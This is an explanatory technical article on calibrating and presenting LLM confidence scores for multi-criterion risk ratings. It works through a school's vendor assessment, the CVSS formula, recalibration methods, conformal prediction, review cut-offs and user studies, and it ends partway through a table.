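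Even an accurate spread answers only part of the critic's objection. Suppose the contract contains an ambiguous clause. In one case, 60% of officers would rate it "high" and 40% "medium", and the model predicts that split. In another, all officers would give the same rating, but the model is uncertain which, and gives "high" a 60% chance and "medium" 40%. The predicted spread is the same in both cases, but two officers would agree with each other 52% of the time in the first (0.6² + 0.4²) and always in the second. To separate the two kinds of doubt, the model would also have to predict how often officers agree, and the tester would need two independent ratings per plan.

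Some of the spread in ratings also comes from mistakes. An officer who overlooked the clause on deletion may change her rating once a colleague points it out, and the reviewers in the MIT pilot resolved all their differences by discussion. A model that perfectly predicted officers' first impressions would predict their oversights too. The rating that officers reach after comparing their reasons is therefore the more useful reference for the school, provided the prompt and the test both define it that way. The officers' independent ratings are still worth recording, because they show which disagreements were resolved by discussion and which plans another panel might have rated differently.

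## From separate criteria to an overall rating

Each percentage in the school's record applies to one line, but the head teacher has a single decision to make about the homework tutor. She therefore needs an overall rating and a confidence score for that rating. Averaging the five percentages would give her the average confidence across the lines, which is not the same as confidence in the overall rating.

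### What an average leaves out

If each of the five ratings has a calibrated confidence score of 80%, four of them will be right on average, however the errors are correlated. The chance that all five are right does depend on that correlation.

| How the errors fall | Chance that all five ratings are right |
|---|---|
| Always together | 80% |
| Independently | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% |
| Never two in the same record | 0% |

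In the last row, every record contains exactly one mistake, because five separate chances of 20% add up to 100%. With p_k for the confidence in criterion k, the limits are

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_k)) ≤ Pr(all right) ≤ smallest p_k

The school's scores of 85, 70, 60, 80 and 90% average 77%. The chance that the whole record is right is 26% if the errors are independent, and without that assumption it could be anything from 0 to 60%.

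An overall rating can be right even if some lines are wrong. Suppose the school counts a plan as high-risk if at least one criterion is high-risk, and uses only the levels "low" and "high". The model rates four criteria "low" at 90% and one "high" at 60%, so the overall rating is "high". It is wrong only if all four low ratings are right and the high one is wrong. With independent errors,

Pr(high overall) = 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 74%

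Suppose a model rates one of a plan's five criteria "high" with 60% confidence and the other four "low" with 90% confidence each, and the overall rating is "high" if any criterion is. If the scores are accurate and the errors are independent, the overall rating has a 74% chance of being right. Neither the average score (84%) nor the lowest (60%) gives this figure. About 14 of the 74 percentage points come from plans on which the criterion rated "high" is really low and at least one of the others is really high. The overall rating would then be right, but the head teacher would look for the problem in the wrong place. If the errors are not independent, the chance that the overall rating is right lies between 60% and 100%.

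The average can even move in the wrong direction. If confidence in the four low ratings drops from 90% to 70%, the average falls to 68%, but the chance that the plan is high-risk rises to 90%. This is because each doubtful "low" may be a missed "high". For the same reason, a plan with five low ratings at 90% has only a 59% chance of being low-risk overall if errors are independent.

With three levels, the printed record doesn't contain enough information to calculate the chance that at least one criterion is high-risk. Privacy is rated "high" with 85% confidence, but the remaining 30% for accuracy of content, for example, might belong to "low" or to "high". Depending on such splits, the chance is between 85 and 95%, again assuming independent errors. The software needs a probability for every level, which could come from the token probabilities.

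### Why errors on different criteria go together

All five ratings depend on the same documents. A model that misreads the supplier's contract may get privacy, security and human oversight wrong at once. If the list of subcontractors is missing, both privacy and security become harder to rate.

Suppose the model misreads the contract in 15% of assessments and then gets all five ratings wrong. In the other 85%, it gets each rating right 94.1% of the time, independently. Each rating is still right 80% of the time overall, but the chance that all five are right is 63%, compared with 33% if errors were independent. The chance that all five are wrong is 15%, compared with 0.03%. If the head teacher discovers that the privacy rating is wrong, the chance that the security rating is also wrong rises from 20% to 76%, so finding one mistake is a reason to recheck the whole record.

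A model can also be too strict or too lenient on every criterion. These errors add up in the total, whereas independent errors would partly cancel out. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The harshest and the most lenient model differed by 219 points on the total of 1,000, an average of about 44 points per competency, or slightly more than one step.

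When one call produces all the ratings, a "high" for privacy might also make a "high" for security more likely. Experiments on a related effect support this concern. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that receive information from a previous evaluation, including its score, and concludes that prior scores make the new judgement less independent. However, the judges received more than the score, and the experiments studied repeated evaluation, not carry-over between criteria.

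### One call for everything or one call for each criterion

The alternative is to send a separate request for each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes this as a common arrangement for open-ended tasks, with a written critique before each verdict.

Sunkavalli tested whether scoring each dimension in a separate call reduces the halo effect, in which a general impression influences separate scores. He measured halo as the correlation among a grader's sub-scores that the essays' actual quality does not explain. Separate calls reduced it by half. He added this test after registering the study's plan and describes the halo results as exploratory. He also found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders.

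Separate calls probably cannot remove the rest, because the model reads the same essay in each call and may form the same impression every time. For the school, separate calls would stop the privacy rating from directly influencing the security rating, but the model could still misread the contract the same way in all five calls.

In a larger comparison, it made little difference whether language models judged one criterion at a time or the whole list at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast, inexpensive models both ways on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. They compared these models with classifiers that return only probabilities, and their main conclusions were the same either way.

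This result does not rule out carry-over, because errors can become more likely to coincide while accuracy on each criterion stays the same. In the first table, for example, accuracy on each criterion is 80% in all three rows. To detect carry-over, a tester has to check whether errors on different criteria occur in the same records. Separate calls are still a reasonable default for five criteria, since Rao and Callison-Burch note that they raise the cost much less than they raise the number of requests.

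### CVSS: when a formula combines the ratings

Security teams already combine separate ratings by formula. For example, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the assessor chooses a level for each of eight base metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: attack vector (where an attacker can reach it from), attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Three describe the impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's security boundary.

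Each level has a fixed number. An attack over a network counts as 0.85 and one that needs local access as 0.55, while high impact counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0. If the scope is unchanged, the formula that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *CoSA* is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

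score = exploitability + impact, at most 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If there is no impact, the score is 0. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

The table applies this formula to two flaws that anyone can easily exploit over a network. One has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the other affects only availability. Each row after the first changes one metric.

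| Error | High impact on C, I and A | High impact on A only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| User interaction: "required" instead of "none" | 8.8 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |
| Attack vector: "local" instead of "network" | 8.4 (high) | 6.2 (medium) |
| Attack complexity: "high" instead of "low" | 8.1 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |
| Availability: "none" instead of "high" | 9.1 (critical) | 0 (none) |

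The same mistake about availability changes the score by 0.7 points in one case and 7.5 in the other. How much an error in one metric matters therefore depends on the values of the other metrics.

The same applies to confidence. Suppose a model gives availability impact a 70% chance of being high, 20% of being low and 10% of being none, and is certain about every other metric. For the first flaw, the three possible scores are 9.8, 9.4 and 9.1, so "critical" is certain. For the second, they are 7.5, 5.3 and 0, so confidence in "high" is only 70%. When several metrics are uncertain, software calculates the confidence in a severity level by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of metric values that lead to it. It can calculate each combination's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its values only if the metrics are independent.

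### How models do on each metric

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose a level for each of eight metrics for more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities, using only the text descriptions. GPT-5 was the most accurate overall. Jiang and colleagues used source code instead. In their system, GPT-4.1 searches the program for evidence on each metric and summarizes it, and a small trained model predicts the levels from those summaries. Neither study reports confidence scores.

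| Metric | GPT-5, from descriptions | Always the most common level, same data | Jiang and colleagues' system, from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% | 78.6% |
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% | 79.4% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% | 57.5% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
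| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 82.9% |

The two systems assessed different vulnerabilities using different evidence, so their figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5's 84.7% on attack complexity is less impressive than its 68% on availability, because always answering "low" for complexity would have scored almost as high.

GPT-5 was right on 79% of the metrics. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for about 15% of vulnerabilities. That share could be as high as 68%, its accuracy on availability, if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

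Jiang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the overall severity level. Their system averaged 77% accuracy across the eight metrics but got the overall level right only 47% of the time. Models that chose the levels from a prompt alone got between 15 and 35% of the overall levels right. If errors on the eight metrics were independent, the system would get all eight right only 10% of the time. It got the overall level right far more often than that because an error on a metric can leave the severity level unchanged. The 47% is a rough figure, since the test sets seem to have contained only about 85 vulnerabilities each.

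In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the official rating for a flaw in an image-decoding function is "network". A malicious image could arrive over the network because another function in the program has an option to skip security checks on downloads. An assessor who sees only the flawed function may conclude that an attacker needs local access and choose "local", because that function only reads data from memory.

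Missing facts may also explain why different models make the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six models were wrong together in 28.7% of cases for availability and 17.9% for attack complexity. These may be percentages of the cases where at least one model was wrong. They cannot be percentages of all vulnerabilities, because GPT-5 was wrong about attack complexity for only 15.3% of those. If the first reading is right, independent errors would put the availability figure at about 0.4%. A classifier that combined the six models' answers raised average accuracy from 78.6% to 79.5%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about a small sample of its errors, it often named missing details, such as the privileges an attacker needs, though a model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence.

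### Giving uncertain criteria less weight

Some methods weight the criteria according to how reliable the ratings seem. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for comparing two chatbot answers. A model decides whether each answer meets each yes/no criterion on a list, and the answer with the higher score wins. Usually every criterion counts equally, so one doubtful verdict can decide the result.

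Their software asks about each criterion in six wordings with the same meaning and takes the majority verdict. It then measures the distance between the share of "yes" verdicts and that majority. If five of six wordings give "yes", the distance is 1/6. For about 2,000 verdicts with known right answers, the software has already measured the distance to the right answer. The weight of the new verdict is

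weight = (1 + number of known cases with at least this distance) / (1 + number of known cases)

If 299 of 1,999 known cases had a distance of 1/6 or more, the weight would be 300/2,000, or 0.15. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and always gets a weight of 1. The software then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for all criteria. With three models on five benchmarks, this method chose the human-preferred answer 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, which counted as half right and are common when a few yes/no criteria have equal weights.

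The method has a mathematical guarantee based on conformal prediction, which compares a new case with known ones. For any threshold α, the chance that a verdict is right but gets a weight of α or less is at most α. For example, no more than 5% of verdicts should be both right and weighted at 0.05 or below.

The guarantee does not limit the weight of wrong verdicts, as Pan and colleagues point out. A misreading that persists through all six wordings gets the full weight of 1. The guarantee also requires the new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the known ones, so known cases about chatbot answers would not support it for school contracts. It holds on average over all criteria, so it could fail for one of them, such as privacy. Finally, it applies to the weights before they are divided by their total. If all five criteria have a weight of 0.15, each ends up with a fifth of the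 total, as if all five had been certain.

Lowering the weight of doubtful ratings can be dangerous in a risk assessment. Suppose four criteria are "low" with a weight of 1 and one is "high" with a weight of 0.15. The high rating makes up less than 4% of the total weight, so the plan looks almost free of risk. Yet under the school's rule, four low ratings at 90% and one high rating at 60% meant a 74% chance that the plan was high-risk. The weights suit a score that adds up merits, but not a rule under which one serious problem makes the whole plan high-risk.

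### Dropping criteria on which models disagree

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove unreliable criteria altogether. At least three judges apply each criterion to a set of cases, and the software estimates how often they all agree:

measurability = (1 + cases with full agreement) / (2 + all cases)

If three models agreed on the privacy rating for 9 of 10 plans, the estimate would be 10/12, or 0.83. If they agreed on 8, it would be 0.75, and a threshold of 0.80 would exclude the criterion. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human ratings, excluding criteria below this threshold raised kappa between the majority verdict and the human ratings from 0.604 to 0.743.

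The gain comes from leaving out criteria, not from correcting verdicts, and on one set of financial tasks the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. On JudgmentBench, a criterion's measurability also correlated only weakly with agreement between the models and human raters (0.127). The models there gave positive verdicts 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human raters, and the filter did not fully remove this difference.

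Full agreement can also result from shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined one classifier's most confident errors and found that 96% of the language models' verdicts on the same items repeated them. Independent errors would have given about 50%.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a later step, in which software selects a limited number of the remaining criteria. The selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value on a measure of how well the criteria distinguish the systems under test. The proof assumes that results on different criteria are independent for systems of equal ability. It does not show that the verdicts are right or that the remaining criteria cover every important risk.

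If models disagreed most about the effect on vulnerable pupils, the filter would remove the criterion for which the school most needs a human opinion. The school could instead keep all five criteria in the overall rating and ask a person to rate any that fall below the threshold.

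## Correcting the scores with checked cases

A supplier that knows how often its tool's ratings have matched experts' can replace the tool's confidence scores with more accurate ones. Researchers call this recalibration. Unlike the training that Damani and colleagues used, it leaves the model unchanged, so it also works with commercial models. However, it requires plans with reference ratings.

### Recalibrating the privacy scores

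Suppose the supplier has 300 school plans, each with a privacy rating agreed by a panel. It runs the tool on all of them, sets 100 aside for testing and learns the correction from the other 200. The tool's confidence scores take only five values, so the supplier can group the ratings by score and count how many in each group match the panel's. The simplest correction, histogram binning, replaces each raw score with the share of matching ratings in its group.

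| Raw score | Ratings | Right | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| 85% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| 95% | 30 | 25 | 83% | 83% | 81% |

With binning, "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%" becomes "confidence 65%", but a raw score of 80% becomes 70%, so ratings with a lower raw score get a higher corrected score. This reversal is probably due to chance, because each group contains so few ratings.

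Isotonic regression prevents reversals by assuming that accuracy never falls as the raw score rises. The software goes through the groups from lowest to highest score. When a group is less accurate than the one before it, the software merges the two, and it repeats this until no reversals remain. Here it merges the 80% and 85% groups, which together have 67 correct ratings out of 100, so both scores become 67%.

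Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·L + b)), where L = ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the raw score and L is its log-odds. The software picks the a and b that make the observed right and wrong ratings most probable. For these 200 ratings, a is about 0.56 and b is about −0.20. A raw score of 85% has an L of 1.73, so a·L + b is 0.77 and the corrected score is 68%. A value of a below 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and b moves them all up or down.

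A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes b at zero. It cannot bring a score of 85% below 50%, even if ratings with that score are right only 40% of the time, as can happen with three risk levels.

With enough cases, the choice of method matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.01 to 0.03. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, the error was already below 0.015.

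The supplier then applies the correction to the 100 plans it set aside. If 30 of them have a raw score of 85% and 20 of those ratings are right, the observed 67% supports the correction. The 200 plans used for fitting cannot provide this test, because binning matches them perfectly by construction. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured the difference on Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. With isotonic regression, the ECE was zero on the cases used for fitting and 0.108 on other cases. (Their 1,065 test items were synthetic, and another language model supplied the labels, so "right" means agreement with that model.)

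A supplier with too few plans to set any aside can use cross-fitting. The supplier divides the plans into five parts, learns the correction from four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

### Why recalibration does not find the wrong ratings

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task. The slope was positive in every case, so neither the order of the scores nor AUROC changed.

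Isotonic regression can turn different scores into equal ones, which may change AUROC slightly. Binning can reduce AUROC more, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither method uses new information about an individual plan. In the supplier's data, 21 of the 60 ratings with a raw score of 85% are wrong. Isotonic regression gives all 60 a score of 67%, which is closer to the 65% that are correct, but the head teacher still cannot tell which 21 are wrong.

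Correcting each criterion separately can change how the criteria rank. Suppose the correction lowers the score for privacy from 85% to 67% and the score for security from 80% to 78%. The head teacher now has a reason to check privacy first, although security had the lower raw score. Khan and Misri found a similar benefit when they corrected four groups of questions separately. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs, fell from 18.2% to 13.7%.

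### How many checked cases are enough

If 45 of 50 ratings with the same score are right, the corrected score is 90%. But the true share could easily be higher or lower. A common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 45 out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 out of 200, it narrows to between 85% and 93%. For the school's score of 85%, with 39 right out of 60, the interval is 52% to 76%. The supplier can be fairly sure that 85% is too high, but not that 65% is the right replacement.

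Binning needs enough cases at every confidence level, and some levels are rare. Only 20 of the supplier's 200 privacy ratings have a score of 70%, so the supplier would need about 500 plans to collect 50 such ratings. Rating those plans on all five criteria would require 2,500 reference ratings.

Methods with fewer adjustable numbers need fewer cases, because every case helps to determine the whole curve. In Khan and Misri's comparison, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items per group to cut the average ECE by at least 35%, Platt scaling needed 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more items per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression is risky with very few cases, and in a group of 25 items it turned every score into exactly 0% or 100%.

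The number of mistakes in the sample also matters. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected the token probabilities of five open models on mathematics problems. Fifty checked answers helped considerably, and harder problems needed fewer. They think this is because a small sample of easy problems contains too few confident mistakes to reveal overconfidence. For example, if a tool's security ratings are right 95% of the time, 50 cases will contain only about two or three mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. The supplier would then have to weight the cases back to their normal proportions, or the corrected scores would be too low.

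### What pooling the criteria can hide

A supplier can save cases by learning one correction for all five criteria. Suppose that among ratings with a raw score of 85%, those on four criteria are right 80% of the time, but those on the effect on vulnerable pupils are right only 50% of the time. With equal numbers of ratings on each criterion, the pooled correction gives

(4 × 80% + 50%) / 5 = 74%

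The pooled figure is 6 points too low for four of the criteria and 24 points too high for vulnerable pupils. A test that pools the criteria in the same way will show no error, because these differences cancel out.

Laya had a similar problem. On questions with 12 options, its confidence averaged 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was 5 points below its accuracy. These errors partly cancelled out in the pooled ECE, which was 0.073, while the average ECE across groups was 0.143. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature for all questions, the pooled ECE rose to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a temperature for each group lowered the average ECE across groups to 0.073.

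Errors on the same plan also tend to occur together, so 500 pooled ratings from 100 plans provide less information than 500 independent cases would. A possible compromise is Platt scaling with one slope a for all criteria and a separate intercept b for each. A difficult criterion could then have lower scores without needing a full set of cases of its own, but the supplier would still have to test each criterion separately.

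### Using a correction from another field

A supplier without enough school plans might use a correction learned from hospital software. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether corrections carry over between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and programming. A small language model produced 40 answers for each kind of task. Other models, used as judges, then compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a probability that it was correct.

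The researchers learned a correction from 24 answers in one domain and tested it on 24 answers in another. They repeated this for eight judges and every ordered pair of domains, for a total of 448 transfers. For comparison, they also learned corrections from just 16 answers in the new domain. Additional judges and a second source of answers brought the total to 1,176 transfers. The table covers the main 448, in which the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414 (lower is better).

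| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, learned in another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, learned in another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, learned in all other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

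Platt scaling probably transferred worse because the intercept b depends on how often the answers were right in the old domain. In a fifth of these fits, the slope also fell almost to zero, so the correction set the confidence score of nearly every answer to the old domain's average accuracy.

For four judges that were more capable, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse. Their raw scores were better to begin with, so a poor correction could do more harm. Scaling from another domain also raised the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge, by 0.052, while correcting with 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by the same amount.

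Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a difference in accuracy between two domains predicts a bad transfer. The correlation was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from another model. Their example shows why equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a good transfer. In one domain, answers scored 25% are right 25% of the time and answers scored 75% are right 75% of the time. In the other, the two groups' accuracies are swapped. If the groups are the same size, accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the scores match the accuracy of each group exactly in the first domain and are off by 50 points in the second.

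Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so some of the apparent harm must be due to chance. The small models that wrote those answers are also very different from current systems. The comparison still suggests that it is better to collect even a few cases of the right kind than to use many of another kind. Sixteen school plans would be a start, though they couldn't establish how accurate the corrected scores are.

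### When the model, the prompt or the plans change

A correction depends on the model that produced the raw scores. When Ma and colleagues applied a correction learned on a Qwen model to a Llama model, the Llama model's ECE on school mathematics rose by 0.46 or 0.66, depending on the method. When they applied a correction learned on the Llama model to the Qwen model, the Qwen model's ECE hardly changed. Retraining a model can also change the correction it needs. Khan and Misri examined 30 retrained versions of Laya and found that the temperature adjustment needed for questions with three to five options ranged from a factor of 1.03, which is almost no adjustment, to a factor of 2.08.

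Changing the prompt can have a similar effect, because Meyer and colleagues found that even rewording the request for confidence changes the scores. If the new wording gives 90% where the old one gave 85%, the supplier's correction will use the wrong row. The new prompt may also change the ratings themselves, and therefore the share of them that are correct.

The plans can change too, even if the model and prompt stay the same. When Khan and Misri put the test texts into capital letters, accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the average ECE over the groups rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Applying the old correction reduced the average ECE to 0.169, and applying one learned on the changed texts reduced it to 0.116. The effect may be larger or smaller when a supplier moves from homework tutors to attendance software.

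When the model or prompt changes, the supplier can rerun the 300 plans, compare the new output with the panel's existing ratings and fit a new correction. New kinds of plan need new expert ratings. A check on 50 plans of a new kind would reveal a fall in accuracy from 70% to 50%, but could easily miss a fall to 62%, because the standard error is about 6 points.

### Giving a set of ratings instead of a percentage

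Conformal prediction uses checked cases to produce a set of possible ratings, such as "medium or high", that should contain the reference rating in, say, 90% of cases. That percentage is called the coverage. As with the overall rating, the software needs a probability for each risk level.

Suppose the supplier has 99 plans with reference ratings. For each one, the software calculates how surprising the panel's rating was to the model:

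surprise = 1 − probability the model gave to the panel's rating

The software sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new plan, the set includes every level with a surprise of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives "high" 77%, "medium" 20% and "low" 3%, the output is "medium or high". For n cases and a permitted error rate α, the software takes the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

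The method works because, when the new plan's surprise is ranked with the old values, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new plan could just as well have been one of the checked plans. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that the method makes no other assumption about how the data are distributed. However, a new kind of product breaks exchangeability, just as it can break a recalibration.

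Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied conformal prediction to ratings from 1 to 5, where the result is an interval instead of a set. In the basic version, the software measures how far the model's ratings are from the human ones in the checked cases. It then adds and subtracts a distance q large enough to cover 90% of those gaps:

interval = model's rating ± q

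The researchers tested nine more elaborate methods on 1,600 summaries that people had rated on four criteria. With one of the best methods and GPT-4o mini as judge, coverage was close to 90% for every criterion, but the intervals averaged 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence. An interval of 2.62 points covers almost two-thirds of the scale, so it gives little information about how coherent a summary is.

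On four reasoning datasets with about 200 cases each, the same method's intervals covered the human rating only 84 to 86% of the time. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases. But having few cases does not lower average coverage in the basic procedure, so the more elaborate methods may also have failed to meet that procedure's conditions. Widening the intervals to the nearest possible ratings raised coverage to between 87 and 90%.

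The checked cases can also improve the rating. For fluency, replacing GPT-4o mini's scores with the midpoints of the intervals reduced the average error from almost 2 points to about 0.5.

Coverage of 90% is an average over all plans, so coverage can be 95% for ordinary plans and 60% for unusual ones. If the supplier pools the criteria, coverage can also be too low for one criterion. A tool could reach 100% by always answering "low, medium or high", so the supplier should report how often the tool gives one, two or three ratings, as well as the coverage for each criterion.

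### Choosing which ratings a person checks

Many users want a cut-off score below which a person checks the rating. They may choose 50% because it seems to mean "more likely right than wrong", or 80% because it seems safe. The supplier's 200 privacy ratings show how each cut-off would work.

| A person checks raw scores below | Accepted without a check | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
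| 50% | 200 | 31% |
| 80% | 180 | 29% |
| 90% | 80 | 24% |
| 95% | 30 | 17% |

With a cut-off of 50%, staff check no ratings. At 80%, they check 20 ratings and find nine of the 61 mistakes. If the supplier wants at most 10% of accepted ratings to be wrong, no cut-off is high enough, so a person has to check every privacy rating. Similarly, in the grading study, at most about a fifth of verdicts could skip a check at a 5% error limit.

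To choose a cut-off for a target error rate, the supplier sorts its checked cases by score, finds the lowest cut-off at which the accepted ratings meet the target, and then tests that cut-off on other cases. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* describes earlier grading systems that set their thresholds on development data in this way. The observed error rate is only an estimate. If 5 of 50 accepted ratings are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 21%, the upper end of the confidence interval, so a cautious supplier would compare that figure with its target.

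Criteria may need different cut-offs. With a target of 10% errors, Khan and Misri's single cut-off on raw scores accepted only 6.9% of answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. Separate cut-offs for each group accepted 45.4%, with 10.3% wrong. A single cut-off on scores corrected separately for each group did about as well (46.3% and 10.5%). Both approaches usually missed the target slightly. Over ten random divisions of the data, the error rate stayed within 10% four times with separate cut-offs and never with corrected scores.

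If the supplier can estimate costs, it can calculate the cut-off directly. Let C be the cost of a check and M the cost of accepting a wrong rating. A rating with a corrected score p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M if nobody checks it. Assuming that a check always finds the mistake, it is worthwhile when

p < 1 − C/M

A cut-off of 50% is therefore right only if a mistake is twice as bad as having to do a check, and 80% only if it is five times as bad. If overlooking a danger to vulnerable pupils is 50 times as bad as having to do a check, the cut-off for that criterion is 98%. A wrong "low" may also be worse than a wrong "high", because it may leave pupils exposed rather than only delay the purchase.

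The formula requires corrected scores, and a cut-off chosen for raw scores has to be reset after the correction. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling learned in other domains but kept the cut-off at 50%, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

Once a cut-off is in use, staff check only the ratings with low confidence scores, so the supplier stops learning whether those with high scores are right. The supplier should therefore also have experts who haven't seen the tool's output rate a random sample of the plans whose ratings it accepted unchecked.

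## Presenting confidence to a user who cannot check the assessment

The head teacher who reads "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%" cannot check it, because she has no panel of experts, earlier cases or legal training. The number can affect her understanding of how often such ratings are right, her trust in the tool and the quality of her decision about the tutor, but these effects can occur separately. For example, she may learn that ratings like this one are right two times in three and trust the tool a little less, yet make the same decision because she cannot tell whether this rating is wrong.

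### What users infer from the wording

Users who see no confidence score still form an impression of how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate these impressions are. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, along with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers less well (discrimination of 0.59 to 0.60) than the model's token probabilities, which they did not see (0.75 to 0.78). On the exam questions, they also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

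In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. Participants' estimates followed the wording but also rose with length. The long explanations did not help people spot mistakes. Discrimination was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with answers that gave only the statement of certainty, typically in nine words. A supplier that adds a page of reasoning to the privacy rating may therefore make the head teacher more confident in it without helping her judge it.

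The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording matched the token probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no group received matched wording throughout. The researchers had also picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them. If a tool scores nearly every rating above 80%, there would be much less variation in confidence for the wording to express.

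Participants in the exam part also answered the questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate, even though it improved their understanding. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better one, but the head teacher, unlike the participants, can pass a question to an expert. A score that improves her understanding could therefore help her more than matched wording helped them.

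### When the score is too high

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the confidence scores are wrong. The researchers showed 126 people photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw a recommendation with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The recommendations came from a fixed script that the researchers presented as an AI assistant, and 70% of them were right. The average confidence was 60, 70 or 80%, depending on the group.

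After ten practice photographs, only 26% of the people who saw the inflated scores recognised them as too high, and 29% of those who saw the low scores recognised them as too low. Most thought the scores were appropriate. Nobody had told them which answers were right, so they could compare the recommendations only with their own judgement. The head teacher is in a worse position because they cannot check the assessment, whereas most people can form some opinion about a photograph of Chicago.

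A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during the practice round. Participants learned whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, whether each of their own choices was correct, and how accurate the assistant had been. The table shows how participants in both experiments did on the 30 photographs that followed.

| Average confidence shown (70% of advice was right) | Help in the practice round | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over first choice |
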